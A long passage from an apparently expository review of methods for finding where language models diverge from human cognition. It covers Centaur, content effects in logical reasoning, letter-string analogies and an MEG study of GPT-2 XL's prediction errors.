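This weakness matters for the best-known criticism of Centaur. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) asked whether Centaur follows the task at all or only picks up statistical patterns in people's responses. On the four tasks where Centaur did best, they removed the instructions, replaced them with an instruction to always answer "J", or removed everything except the sequence of choices. Centaur still predicted people's responses better than the cognitive models did on all four tasks when the instructions were removed or replaced, and on two when only the choices were left.

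Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions. Its results when told to answer "J" are good evidence that it does not reliably follow them, although it may have learned in training to predict people whatever the prompt says. Its better performance than the cognitive models is weaker evidence, because the four tasks include the gardening task. Centaur also did significantly better with its original input than in any of the altered conditions, so it uses some of the information that Liu and Ding removed.

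The preprint contains evidence consistent with the criticism. On two datasets, Centaur exceeded the estimated noise ceiling, and Binz and colleagues attribute this to its use of patterns across a person's successive choices. When they made it predict each choice separately, it only matched the cognitive models and reached roughly half the ceiling, so its advantage on those two datasets came from information about the person's earlier choices.

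Other critics dispute what Centaur can explain. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour without proposing any mechanism of cognition, and would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity. These criticisms matter less for finding candidate tasks than for building a theory of the mind, because a gap between Llama and Centaur still shows that people's choices have a pattern Llama missed. But the pattern might be as simple as a habit of repeating the last choice, so the gap alone doesn't show whether the pattern is worth studying.

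Training on human choices also does not carry over reliably to other tasks. On CogGym's text experiments, Centaur scored 0.42, while the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.48. Centaur was built from the version without instruction tuning, which may explain the difference.

### Sentences on which two models disagree

Existing experiments may miss the questions on which a model fails because they weren't designed to find them. Golan, Siegelman and their co-authors (2022) instead searched for "controversial" sentence pairs, where one model assigns a higher probability to the first sentence and another model to the second. Their nine models ranged from simple counts of two- and three-word sequences to GPT-2.

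Researchers collected pairs of sentences for which two language models disagreed about which sentence was more probable. They found some pairs by searching a large collection of existing sentences. They made others by starting with a natural sentence and replacing its words one at a time, keeping changes that made the sentence less probable for one model but not for the other. They then showed people both sentences in each pair and asked which was more likely to occur.

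Suppose model A gives two sentences log-probabilities of −30 and −38, and model B gives them −41 and −33. A rates the first sentence as more probable and B the second, so whichever sentence people choose, one model has failed to predict their choice. An ordinary pair, such as a normal sentence and the same words scrambled, probably wouldn't show which model predicts people better, because both models would give the higher probability to the sentence people choose.

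Of the nine models, GPT-2 matched human choices best, though it still had clear failures. All nine are long out of date, but the procedure still works for any two models that provide sentence probabilities.

However, it can't find errors that both models make. This is a serious limit, because current models seem to share many of their errors. Wu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to match people well or badly on the same experiments. In one of their examples, participants learn that an unknown program produced 15, 39 and 35, and judge whether it is likely to produce 41. Only 18% of people said yes, although there were just 11 of them. Gemini, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 said yes in every run, reasoning that all the numbers are odd. A search for disagreement between any two of these models would have missed this question.

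### Tasks that people find easy

According to *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), research on such failures usually begins when someone notices a model failing a simple test. A larger evaluation then checks how general the failure is. The paper also counts as failures cases where a model appears to succeed but fails after small changes in wording, so a task on which a model scores well can still be a candidate.

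ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a large collection of tasks chosen on this principle. The tasks are interactive, game-like environments whose rules and goals the player has to work out. People can solve all of them, but the best frontier model in the April 2026 revision of the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. This gap made the benchmark seem excellent for studying how people and models differ.

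The gap soon narrowed. The foundation's July page on Claude Opus 5 reports a score of 30.16%, and its September page, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, reports 62.7% on the Standard harness, the software that connects any company's model to the environments in the same way. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on a different harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long session. Because the model was the same, much of the remaining gap on the Standard harness seems to depend on how the model keeps track of a session. Comparisons with people need to control for such differences between harnesses.

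An accuracy gap can therefore close before a year-long study of it is published. Error patterns would be safer to study if they last longer, and CogGym offers some evidence that they do. On its text experiments, GPT-4o, released in May 2024, scored 0.52, and GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, scored 0.51. Across all the models, agreement with people rose much more slowly than scores on science, mathematics and coding tests. Among the open-weight models, larger ones matched people better, but once the researchers accounted for size, a later release date made no significant difference on text or images.

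However, agreement can improve quickly, as it did on images, where the same two OpenAI models went from 0.30 to 0.47. The newest models in CogGym date from April 2026, before most of the progress on ARC-AGI-3. Companies also have more reason to train for a public benchmark with right answers than for agreement with people about blame or the price of a laptop, which may partly explain the slow progress. A low R² in 2024 and another in 2026 could come from different questions, so researchers would have to compare old and new models item by item to show that a pattern of errors has lasted.

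A model that solves 99.9% of a benchmark makes almost no errors to compare with people's, so a researcher would have to compare effort instead, such as the number of actions or the length of the written reasoning.

### Predicting the next word of a spoken story

The gap between people and language models sometimes depends on whether people hear or read the material. Botch and Finn (2024), in *Humans diverge from language models when predicting spoken language*, had 150 people listen to a true story and another 150 read its transcript word by word, at the speed of the recording. Both groups guessed the next word at selected points. Nine language models, including GPT-2 XL and Llama 2, predicted the same words from the text.

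The researchers used GPT-2 XL to help choose the words. They kept only content words, such as nouns and verbs, and sorted them by whether the model's prediction had high confidence and whether it was close in meaning to the real word. They then sampled from all four combinations in their natural proportions, so the sample included both successes and failures of the model.

Listeners guessed words most accurately, followed by readers, and both groups did better than all nine models. The listeners' advantage over readers was larger when GPT-2 XL was uncertain. GPT-2 XL's estimates of each word's predictability also correlated slightly more strongly with the readers' success (0.45) than with the listeners' (0.39).

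Both groups guessed the same words, so the gap between listeners and models can be split into the gap between listeners and readers and the gap between readers and models. Only listeners could use the speaker's intonation and rhythm, which probably explains much of why they did better than readers. It cannot explain why readers also beat the models. One possible reason is that the models received only the previous 100 words, while the readers had followed the whole story. Goldstein and colleagues had found people and GPT-2 almost equally accurate on a podcast, but they tested every word, including small grammatical ones.

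Botch and Finn also used fMRI recordings of eight people listening to the same story. They replaced the real words with human guesses or a model's guesses, and used GPT-2 XL's representations of each to predict brain activity. The human guesses gave smaller prediction errors across much of the brain. This may add little to the behavioural result, because the human guesses were closer than the model's to the words heard in the scanner.

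Models and people can differ even when sound plays no part. *Can Language Models Trained on Written Monologue Learn to Predict Spoken Dialogue?* tested two versions of GPT-2 after further training on transcripts of conversations. The models were given pairs of remarks in which the first stayed the same and the speaker of the second changed. The change of speaker affected how predictable the words were to the models, but not in the way it affected people. *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text* (Vaidya, Turek and Huth, 2023) found another difference by repeating passages within a text. This suggests that a simple change can turn even material on which people and models normally agree into a candidate task.

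## Designing tasks that isolate one difference

When a model fails a puzzle that most people solve, it may be unable to do the reasoning, or it may have failed at something else the puzzle requires, often the answer format. In a false-belief test, for example, the model must predict what someone with outdated information will think. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a base model, which has not been trained to follow instructions, may not answer in the required form even when it gives the correct ending a higher probability than the wrong one.

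Tokenisation can also cause a failure. A token often contains several letters, so a model can fail a puzzle about single letters before any reasoning starts. Long prompts strain memory, and Song and colleagues cite evidence that earlier information disrupts the retrieval of later updates much more in models than in people.

Two other problems can hide a gap between models and people. If a published puzzle and its answer were in a model's training data, the model may get the puzzle right without reasoning. And if online participants click through the questions without thinking, the human score will be too low.

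Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, how that ability shows on a particular occasion. Passing or failing one test does not prove whether the ability is present. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns that a model can reach high accuracy through shallow shortcuts.

### Changing one thing at a time

A minimal pair is two questions that differ in a single respect. In one pair, the first question begins "If seas are bigger than puddles, then puddles are" and offers the endings "smaller than seas" and "bigger than seas". The second begins "If seas are smaller than puddles" and offers the same endings. The questions are the same length and share nearly all their words, but the logical answer to the second contradicts common knowledge.

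Suppose people score 90% on the first kind of question and 85% on the second, while a model scores 70% and 40%. The 20-point gap on the first kind might come entirely from the answer format. The format is the same on the second kind, where the gap is 45 points, so the extra 25 points probably come from the conflict with everyday knowledge. This subtraction is unreliable if any of the scores is close to 100% or to chance, because a score near either limit has little room to move further.

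Researchers isolate one difference in fMRI studies with sentences that swap who did what, in reading studies that pair a misleading sentence with an unambiguous version, and in reasoning tasks built from abstract icons.

With logic problems, researchers can keep the form of an argument and change its content. The table shows four syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. An argument is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are.

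| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | No flowers are animals. All reptiles are animals. So no flowers are reptiles. | No flowers are animals. All reptiles are flowers. So no reptiles are animals. |
| Invalid | No flowers are reptiles. All reptiles are animals. So no flowers are animals. | No flowers are reptiles. All flowers are animals. So no reptiles are animals. |

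Someone who follows only the logic judges all four arguments correctly. Someone who judges only by whether the conclusion sounds true gets the valid argument with the believable conclusion and the invalid one with the unbelievable conclusion right. Someone who always answers "valid" also gets two right, the two valid ones. The last two people have the same average score, so a researcher has to look at the score for each kind of argument to tell them apart.

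The content effect is accuracy when belief and logic agree minus accuracy when they conflict. It is 100 percentage points for the person who goes by belief and zero for the other two.

### Content effects in people and models

Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, gave three kinds of logic problem to people and five language models, including Chinchilla and GPT-3.5. The problems were comparisons like the one in the puddle example, syllogisms, and the Wason selection task, a card puzzle from the 1960s. In the main experiment, 625 people in the UK each answered one question of each kind, so nobody could improve through practice.

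Versions of these puzzles appear in online articles and course materials, so the researchers wrote new ones with the same designs. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (preprint, 2022) describes twelve sets like the one in the table, each with four syllogisms about the same three things. The researchers also made versions with nonsense words, such as "vuffs" and "feps", that neither people nor models should have beliefs about.

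On the comparisons, people and models were highly accurate, and believable content made no significant difference to accuracy. On the syllogisms, people and all five models did better when belief and logic agreed. They tended to accept a believable conclusion whether or not it followed. When the conclusion was unbelievable, the answers of people and most of the models depended more on the logic. Chinchilla and a smaller version of Google's PaLM 2 instead relied on belief about equally in both cases.

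These results depended partly on scoring. The researchers counted as the model's answer the one whose probability rose most when the question was added. When they instead counted the most probable answer, several models answered "valid" to every syllogism. In the other models, the effect of belief went in the same direction as before.

In the Wason task, participants choose which of four cards to turn over to check a rule. In one realistic version, the rule is that clients who go skydiving must have a parachute, and the cards show "skydiving", "mountain biking", "parachute" and "wetsuit". The correct choices are "skydiving" and "wetsuit", because only those clients could be breaking the rule. In an arbitrary version, the rule is that cards with a plural word must have a positive emotion.

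Both people and models did better on the realistic rules than on the arbitrary ones, though the advantage was only marginally significant for two of the models. But people did no better than chance overall, and the larger models generally beat them. Inattention is one possible reason, so the researchers offered a second group of 360 people an extra £0.50 for a correct answer, but this made little difference. The slowest 15% of participants, who took more than 80 seconds, did beat chance on the realistic rules. This might mean that thinking for longer helps, or that more careful people take longer.

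Realistic and arbitrary rules do not form a minimal pair. Each realistic rule came with an extra sentence of context, and people spent about 12 seconds longer on these questions. It might also be harder to notice that "crises" is plural than that a surgeon is a doctor. The researchers tested Chinchilla on such small steps separately and found that they were about equally hard for both kinds of rule.

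They also shuffled the parts of realistic rules to make odd ones, such as a rule that doctors must have a parachute. Models still scored well above chance on these, but they were generally close to chance when a rule contradicted common sense, for example by requiring skydivers to have a wetsuit. People did badly on both kinds of rule. Familiar parts seem to help models even when a rule makes no sense, as long as the rule doesn't contradict what they have learned.

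The errors differed too. People often picked the two cards that the rule mentions, such as "skydiving" and "parachute". Models made this mistake less often, but more often picked a card the rule does not apply to, such as "mountain biking". With the simpler scoring, however, some models' errors came closer to people's. People also clicked on one card at a time and could change their minds, while models had to give both cards at once. The models' higher accuracy is therefore better established than the difference in errors.

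All five models are now old. Lampinen and colleagues found similar effects in several newer Gemini models, and that asking large models to write out their reasoning could sometimes reduce these effects. In a 2025 preprint, *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi found that validity and plausibility are closely aligned in models' internal representations, which might explain why models confuse them. They also cite work that found content effects in a wider range of logical arguments.

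A 2026 competition, SemEval Task 11, made the content effect part of the score. It used 960 syllogisms, balanced for validity and believability in the same way as the table. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) gives the formula:

score = accuracy / [1 + ln(1 + content effect)]

A system's score is its accuracy, reduced by any content effect. Many entrants did not rely on the language model alone. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a system in which a language model translates each argument into logical notation and a separate program checks whether it is valid. Such systems show how to get around the effect, but not whether the strongest models of 2026 still have it. The effect may well be smaller in those models because they usually write out intermediate steps, but this is a guess.

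### A familiar rule with an unfamiliar alphabet

Letter-string analogies ask people to apply a change they have just seen to new letters. If a b c d changes to a b c e, most people say i j k l should change to i j k m. In 2023, Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported that GPT-3 beat the average of 57 students on most types of these puzzles. Such puzzles had been in print for decades, and critics suspected that GPT-3 was relying on similar examples in its training data. Hodel and West (*Response*, 2023) therefore put the alphabet in a random order, and GPT-3 did much worse than people.

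Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a more systematic version with GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols. In one alphabet, u and b swap places. If a u c d changes to a u c e, then q r s t should change to q r s b. A solver who answers q r s u has probably used the usual alphabet. They printed the alphabet above every puzzle given to the models, even when it was in the usual order, so the longer prompt can't explain a drop in accuracy on the altered alphabets.

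Each of 263 people received 14 puzzles, and four people were excluded for failing attention checks. On the simplest puzzles, people's accuracy stayed about the same whatever the alphabet, while the models' accuracy fell when the alphabet changed, most of all with symbols. Averaged over all the alphabets, people scored 75% and GPT-4 scored 45%.

The researchers also made the puzzles harder, for example by reversing the order of the letters or putting an irrelevant letter between them. With three such complications, people scored 26% and GPT-4 scored 20%. The gap shrank from 30 points to 6, mainly because both got most of the puzzles wrong. A study that used only the hardest puzzles would have suggested that people and models were similar.

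Increasing the difficulty in steps can also show what a model's accuracy depends on. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 70B did worse the more the alphabet differed from the usual one, even with a worked example in the prompt.

Lewis and Mitchell checked whether the models understood the new alphabets by asking which letter came before or after a given letter. GPT-4 always identified the next letter correctly and almost always identified the previous one, so its failures did not come from being unable to read the alphabet.

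They found another drop on digit matrices, a text version of a visual puzzle. Webb and colleagues invented the task for their 2023 study, so the models are unlikely to have seen the exact task before. A simple matrix has the rows 2 2 2, 5 5 5 and 6 6 blank, and the solver fills in the blank. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) says only that the text version "arguably" keeps the demands of the visual one, but this does not make the comparison unfair, because people and models both saw the text version.

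When the blank in digit puzzles moved from the last position to a random one, people's accuracy rose from 72% to 77%, while GPT-4's fell from 81% to 48%. Replacing the digits with symbols changed neither score much. GPT-4 could identify the position of the blank in all nine versions of a test puzzle. It may have done better with the blank at the end because the puzzle was then an ordinary next-word problem.

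The order of the answers also affected GPT-4's accuracy. On 18 questions about which of two stories was more like a third, the model was right every time when the correct story came first, but only 13 times when it came second. People were right 78% of the time in both orders. Presenting each question in both orders keeps researchers from mistaking this bias for good or bad reasoning.

### The dispute over counting

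Webb and colleagues had a different explanation for the failures with rearranged alphabets. They argued that a solver has to convert each letter to its position to see how two letters are related in an unfamiliar alphabet, and that language models are bad at counting. GPT-4 might therefore have failed even if it could reason by analogy.

In a 2024 preprint, Webb, Holyoak and Lu tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run computer code. This version could also write out its reasoning, while ordinary GPT-4 had to give only the answer, so code was not the only difference between them. The published paper, *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2025), includes controls for this.

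Ordinary GPT-4 solved 21.7% of the puzzles. The version that could use code did about as well as the 196 human participants, with no significant difference. When the researchers told it not to use code, its score fell to 22.5%. Asking ordinary GPT-4 to reason step by step helped somewhat, but it still did worse than people. The code only found the positions of letters, and GPT-4 wrote it without being told that positions mattered.

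The wrong answers were similar too. If f g h i changes to f g h j, someone might conclude that the last letter always becomes j. This rule fits the example but is less abstract than the intended one. Such rules accounted for 38% of GPT-4's errors with code and 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's earlier data.

In their reply to the preprint, Lewis and Mitchell argued that a solver needs to understand what "next" means in any ordered list, but doesn't need to know that b is the sixth letter. They had designed the puzzles to test that understanding. They also noted that code helped less with puzzles about sorting letters or correcting a sequence, and that Webb and colleagues had not tried it with symbols.

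The two teams' checks seem to conflict, possibly because they tested different steps in solving an analogy. GPT-4 could name the next letter in a new alphabet almost perfectly, but it identified the distance between two letters correctly only 10.8% of the time. The solver of an analogy first works out how the letters in the example are related, then applies that relationship to other letters. Naming the next letter tests the second step, while finding the distance tests something closer to the first. GPT-4 may therefore have been able to apply a rule in a new alphabet without being able to discover it there. The teams also used different versions of GPT-4, which may explain some of the difference.

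Both teams found that GPT-4 without code did much worse than people, so the gap in accuracy is well supported for that model. The results with code show that this gap is not good evidence that GPT-4 lacked analogical reasoning altogether, but they don't show that it reasoned as people do. Webb and colleagues say that people do not need code to count a list.

The teams still disagree about whether keeping track of an unfamiliar order is part of analogical reasoning or a separate skill. More accuracy scores are unlikely to settle this, because the answer depends on what "analogical reasoning" means. A useful experiment would print each letter's position next to it and give the puzzles to ordinary GPT-4. If the gap closed, finding positions would be the main difficulty. The counting explanation doesn't obviously apply to the digit matrices with a moved blank. Neither team tested later reasoning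 models, which may well solve all of these puzzles.

### Matching instructions and practice

A task can require skills it isn't meant to test, which psychologists call auxiliary demands. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, compared more and less demanding ways of testing the same ability. For grammar, the more demanding test was to ask a model whether a sentence is correct, and the less demanding one was to compare the probabilities the model gives to a correct sentence and an incorrect one. Models did worse on the more demanding tests of analogies, reflective reasoning, word prediction and grammar, and the difference was largest for models with fewer parameters or less training data. Most brain comparisons use small open-weight models, so a failure in one of them could easily come from the test's auxiliary demands.

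Lampinen's study of nested grammar, described earlier, shows how uneven instructions can change a conclusion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) argues that guidance given only to people reduced the auxiliary demands on them. Once Chinchilla also had some guidance, it performed about as well as people, and the results no longer supported the claim that language models in general cannot handle this grammar.

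A researcher could separate the effect of the guidance from that of the newer model by testing an old and a new model, each with and without the guidance. Testing people without the guidance would also show how much they had depended on it.

Practice examples can both explain a task and teach it. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested two small models on letter strings. With two worked examples, both models mostly solved puzzles in which the last letter moves forward, but puzzles in which the first letter moves back remained harder. On those, one model got the changed letter right only 23.6% of the time but always got the unchanged last letter right. It followed the format but failed to make the change, and scoring only the whole answer would have hidden this.

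Examples can also widen a difference. When Lampinen and colleagues gave Chinchilla five solved Wason puzzles, it improved more on realistic rules than on arbitrary ones, so the content effect grew. On syllogisms, five examples reduced the effect only slightly.

Copying the human instructions word for word does not guarantee a fair test. Lewis and Mitchell tried three prompts, including one that closely followed the instructions for people and contained a worked example. All three models did better with a shorter prompt that had no example, and the researchers used that one. This makes it less likely that the models' lack of practice explains the gap between them and people.

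### A checklist for a reasoning divergence

A gap should pass every check in the table before researchers call it a divergence in reasoning. The models' advantage over people on the Wason task and people's advantage over GPT-4 on simple letter-string puzzles each fail at least one check.

| Check | Wason task | Letter strings |
|---|---|---|
| The questions are new, so the model can't have memorised the answers | Yes | Yes |
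| The versions differ in one respect | No, realistic rules have an extra sentence | Mostly, but a new alphabet may also require counting |
| People and models have equivalent instructions, practice and ways to answer | Instructions yes, ways to answer no | People had an example, and models did better without one |
| The model can read the material and do the small steps | Yes, for Chinchilla | GPT-4 could name neighbouring letters but not distances |
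| Participants were paying attention | Uncertain, and a bonus made little difference | Yes, with attention checks |
| Scores are far enough from chance and from 100% to move | No, people were near chance | Yes, on the simple puzzles |
| The gap survives other prompts and scoring methods | Accuracy mostly, errors less so | GPT-4 stayed behind with step-by-step reasoning |
| The gap remains when the model gets help with side tasks | Not tested | No, code closed it |
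| The gap appears in several models, including current ones | Older models only | Older models only |

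## Searching brain recordings for what a model fails to predict

To write a minimal pair, a researcher must first guess how a model might differ from people. Zhou and colleagues wanted a method that could suggest differences nobody had thought to test. They used GPT-2 XL to predict the brain activity of people following a story, picked out the sentences where its predictions were worst, and had other language models describe what those sentences had in common. They then trained GPT-2 XL on the knowledge it seemed to lack and checked whether its predictions improved. The 2023 preprint differs from the final version, presented at NeurIPS in 2024, in ways that affect how much to trust the result.

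### From recordings to errors

Eight people read chapter 9 of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* in an MEG scanner, and four of them also read chapter 10. The two chapters total 9,651 words. The scanner had 306 sensors at 102 positions around the head. Each word was on screen for half a second, and the researchers reduced the signal to one value every 25 milliseconds, which gives 20 values per sensor for each word. The final version of the paper adds recordings of one person listening to six stories from The Moth, an organisation that stages true stories told aloud.

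Because MEG is noisy, Zhou and colleagues predicted each reader's recording from the other readers' recordings and averaged the results. This keeps the activity that readers share and removes much of the rest. They argue that if GPT-2 XL still predicts the brain response to a word badly after this step, the error probably reflects a real difference between the model and the brain.

They gave GPT-2 XL each word with the 99 words before it, then used ridge regression to predict the MEG signal from the model's internal representation. They divided the text into ten continuous stretches and predicted the signal for each one with a regression fitted to the other nine. This avoids the leak that Hadidi and colleagues found in the Schrimpf study.

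The preprint used the last of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers. The final version used layer 7, whose predictions had a correlation of up to 0.53 with the recordings, compared with 0.43 for the last layer. Predictions were best over the visual areas at the back of the head 75 to 100 milliseconds after a word appeared, over the temporal lobes at 175 to 250 milliseconds, and further forward at 250 to 375 milliseconds. The researchers attribute the first peak to seeing the word, because GPT-2 XL's representations contain information related to word length.

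For each word, the researchers averaged the squared difference between the actual and predicted signal across the sensors that the model could predict better than chance. If two sensors register 3 and 1 and the regression predicts 2 and 1, the mean squared error is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. Doubling both the signal and the prediction would raise the error to 2, although the model would have captured the same proportion of the response. Words that provoke strong brain responses can therefore rank among the worst predicted even if the model represents them well. Emotional words may be an example.

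Differences in noise could have a similar effect. Chapter 10 had half as many readers, so its averaged signal was probably less reliable. Two of the properties the search later proposed mention trolls and the longest game of Quidditch, which are both in chapter 10, so the search may have partly detected which chapter a sentence came from.

As with any encoding model, a large error can reveal only information that is in the brain signal but missing from the encoding model, and another layer of the language model may contain it. *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026) points out that a small error does not show which parts of the representation carry the relevant information. Averaging across readers also hides differences that only some people show. Each word stayed on the screen for half a second, so readers could not slow down or go back,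 and the recordings cannot show where they would have.

### Having language models describe the errors

Zhou and colleagues selected a divergent set of 100 sentences with large prediction errors and a convergent set of 100 with small ones. In the preprint, a sentence qualified if it contained one of the 100 worst-predicted or best-predicted words, so a single word could put a long sentence in either set.

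They compared the sets with a method from Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*. One language model, GPT-3, reads samples from both sets and a description of the researcher's goal, and lists possible differences. A second model, FLAN-T5-XXL, then checks each proposal against sentences that GPT-3 did not see. It receives one sentence and one property, such as "contain figurative language", and answers yes or no. The score is called validity:

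validity = share of divergent sentences with the property − share of convergent sentences with it

If the checker finds figurative language in 50% of the divergent sentences and 30% of the convergent ones, validity is 0.20.

Zhong and colleagues tested their system on 300 artificial pairs of text collections. Each pair had a known difference related to the goal, such as topic, and a more obvious one unrelated to it, such as language. With GPT-3 as the proposer, the system identified the right difference 12% of the time, or 4% without the checker. Using GPT-4 as the proposer, with the checker, raised the 12% to 27%. An earlier system did much better on a test that looks easier, with its best version producing descriptions similar to human ones on 76% of 54 real classification tasks (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022, *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*).

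The lower figures are probably more relevant to a novel, because sentences from one scene share characters, places and events that could distract the proposer. The checker is also imperfect. Over 13 discoveries on real texts, its validity scores had a rank correlation of 0.71 with scores based on human judgements. In the five examples that Zhong and colleagues describe in detail, the checker's scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.38, and the human-based scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.16.

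### What the search proposed

The table lists some of the highest-ranked properties for GPT-2 XL and for Llama-2 7B, on which Zhou and colleagues repeated the search.

| Proposed property of the divergent sentences | Model and layer | Validity | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual settings or creatures | GPT-2 XL, last layer | 0.175 | 0.075 |
| A lot of dialogue | GPT-2 XL, last layer | 0.172 | 0.086 |
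| Figurative language | GPT-2 XL, last layer | 0.137 | 0.141 |
| References to characters' emotions | GPT-2 XL, last layer | 0.106 | 0.200 |
| Action or movement | Llama-2 7B, layer 3 | 0.300 | 0.005 |
| Specific objects or locations | Llama-2 7B, layer 3 | 0.237 | 0.013 |
| Specific events or actions | Llama-2 7B, layer 3 | 0.237 | 0.029 |
| Dangerous or frightening situations | Llama-2 7B, layer 3 | 0.150 | 0.056 |

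None of the top ten properties for GPT-2 XL's last layer was statistically significant. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their samples were small and treat the list as a starting point. Zhong and colleagues had their system discard anything with a p-value above 0.001, but their collections averaged about 17,000 texts each.

In the preprint, they grouped the properties into emotion, figurative language and physical commonsense (knowledge of how everyday objects behave). The grouping took a fair amount of judgement. They counted "trolls and duels" as physical commonsense, though following a sentence about a troll takes little knowledge of objects. They left dialogue, which ranked second, out of all three groups. They also noted that earlier research had found language models weak in all three areas. This makes the groups more plausible, but it also means existing hypotheses helped shape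 a search that was supposed to start without any.

The search on layer 7 again produced properties related to emotions and social interaction. In the final version, the researchers pursued social and emotional intelligence and physical commonsense, and dropped figurative language. They did not pursue complex sentence structure, although it also ranked high. On the Moth stories, most of the proposed properties were not significant. These recordings came from only one listener, so the researchers could not use other people's recordings to separate shared activity from noise. The listener also heard the speakers' tone of voice, while GPT-2 XL had only their words, so an emotional difference on these stories could come from the sound.

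Ten people then checked the proposals for *Harry Potter*, using the ten highest-ranked and the ten lowest-ranked properties. In each of 1,400 trials, a participant read one of these properties and two sentences, one divergent and one convergent, and chose the sentence that fitted the property better or answered that both fitted it equally well. The published counts add up to 1,399.

| Properties | Divergent sentence fits better | Equal | Convergent sentence fits better |
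|---|---|---|---|
| Ten highest-ranked | 377 | 122 | 209 |
| Ten lowest-ranked | 336 | 159 | 196 |

Over all the trials, participants chose the divergent sentence far more often than the convergent one (p < 10⁻¹⁰). Excluding ties, they chose it 64% of the time for the highest-ranked properties and 63% for the lowest-ranked. Responses to the two groups did differ significantly (p = 0.024), mainly because the lowest-ranked properties produced more ties. GPT-3 had proposed all of the properties as descriptions of the divergent set, so the check supports its proposals in general but gives little reason to prefer emotion or physical events to the lowest-ranked properties.

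The divergent sentences may have been longer or more eventful, so that almost any description fitted them better. That would also explain why complex sentence structure ranked high. Matching the two sets for length before running the search would test this. The p-values may be too low, because one participant did 500 of the trials and the tests treat every trial as independent.

### Training as a test of the cause

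If GPT-2 XL predicts brain recordings poorly because it lacks social or physical knowledge, training it on that knowledge should reduce the errors, especially on words that involve it. This is a better test of the explanation than the search, because researchers could see if the errors did not fall as expected.

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 XL on Social IQa, which has 33,400 training questions about people's feelings and motives, and another on PiQA, which has 16,100 about everyday tasks. One PiQA question asks whether to pour boiled butter onto a plate or into a jar (the jar is correct). Each copy scored every option as a continuation of the question, and training raised the correct option's score relative to the others. After training, accuracy was 54.9% on Social IQa, where guessing gives 33.3%, and 73.9% on PiQA, where guessing gives 50%.

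In the preprint, the social copy made better predictions than the original at most sensors from 50 to 300 milliseconds after a word appeared. The physical copy's predictions were better than the original's at almost all sensors from 50 to 275 milliseconds, but worse at almost all of them outside that window. The final version also reports improvement at most sensors during the periods when the brain processes language.

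Because of this timing, the researchers think training improved the match with language comprehension in particular. However, they expected the brain to start processing meaning at about 175 milliseconds, and both windows start much earlier. Both windows also include the peak at 75 to 100 milliseconds that the researchers attribute to seeing the word. Some of the gain may therefore come from word length. Toneva's group suspected that this kind of feature explained text models' success in the auditory cortex. A count of sensors also doesn't measure how large the improvement was.

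The comparison between kinds of word is more convincing. Three raters marked the social and physical words in chapter 9. The social copy's errors decreased more for social words than for other words, and the physical copy's decreased more for physical words. When the researchers tested each copy on the other category, the social copy's improvement did not differ significantly between physical and other words. The physical copy improved slightly more on social words, but not significantly, and the researchers point out that PiQA includes some social questions, such as how to cheer up a sad friend. It is not obvious why a general improvement would be larger for the words that match each copy's training.

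The physical category is very broad, though. Raters were asked to mark people and objects but not pronouns, so "physical" words were mostly names and concrete nouns. PiQA is full of object names, and training on it may have improved the model's representation of such nouns without teaching it how objects behave. The social category was harder to apply. The raters' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), was 0.87 for physical words and 0.54 for social ones.

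Another possible explanation is that the fine-tuned copies were better at language in general. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) argues that a model needs to be aligned with the brain to keep its linguistic competence, so the two could easily improve together. As a control, Zhou and colleagues trained the original and both copies to predict the next word in other chapters of the book, then tested them on held-out passages. The average loss, where lower is better, was 0.088 for the original, 0.115 for the social copy and 0.100 for the physical copy. The copies did no better than the original and may have done slightly worse, which counts against this explanation.

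These losses are suspiciously low. If they are ordinary negative log-likelihoods per token, 0.088 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 92%. By comparison, GPT-2's top guess was right for only 36% of the words in the podcast study by Goldstein and colleagues. A scaling error might explain the low figures, and the comparison between the three models could still hold if the error affected them all equally. The control also measured the models after extra training on *Harry Potter*, so it is only indirect evidence about the models that predicted the MEG data.

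A more serious problem is that every explanation passed its test. The preprint also fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on 9,600 questions about figurative language, and the match with the brain improved at most sensors from 100 to 225 milliseconds. A useful control would be training that should not improve the match, such as multiple-choice questions about geography. If it did, the researchers could not attribute the overall gain to social or physical knowledge, although the differences between kinds of word would still need explaining. Training on complex sentences would also have been useful, because the search had suggested sentence complexity as a rival explanation.

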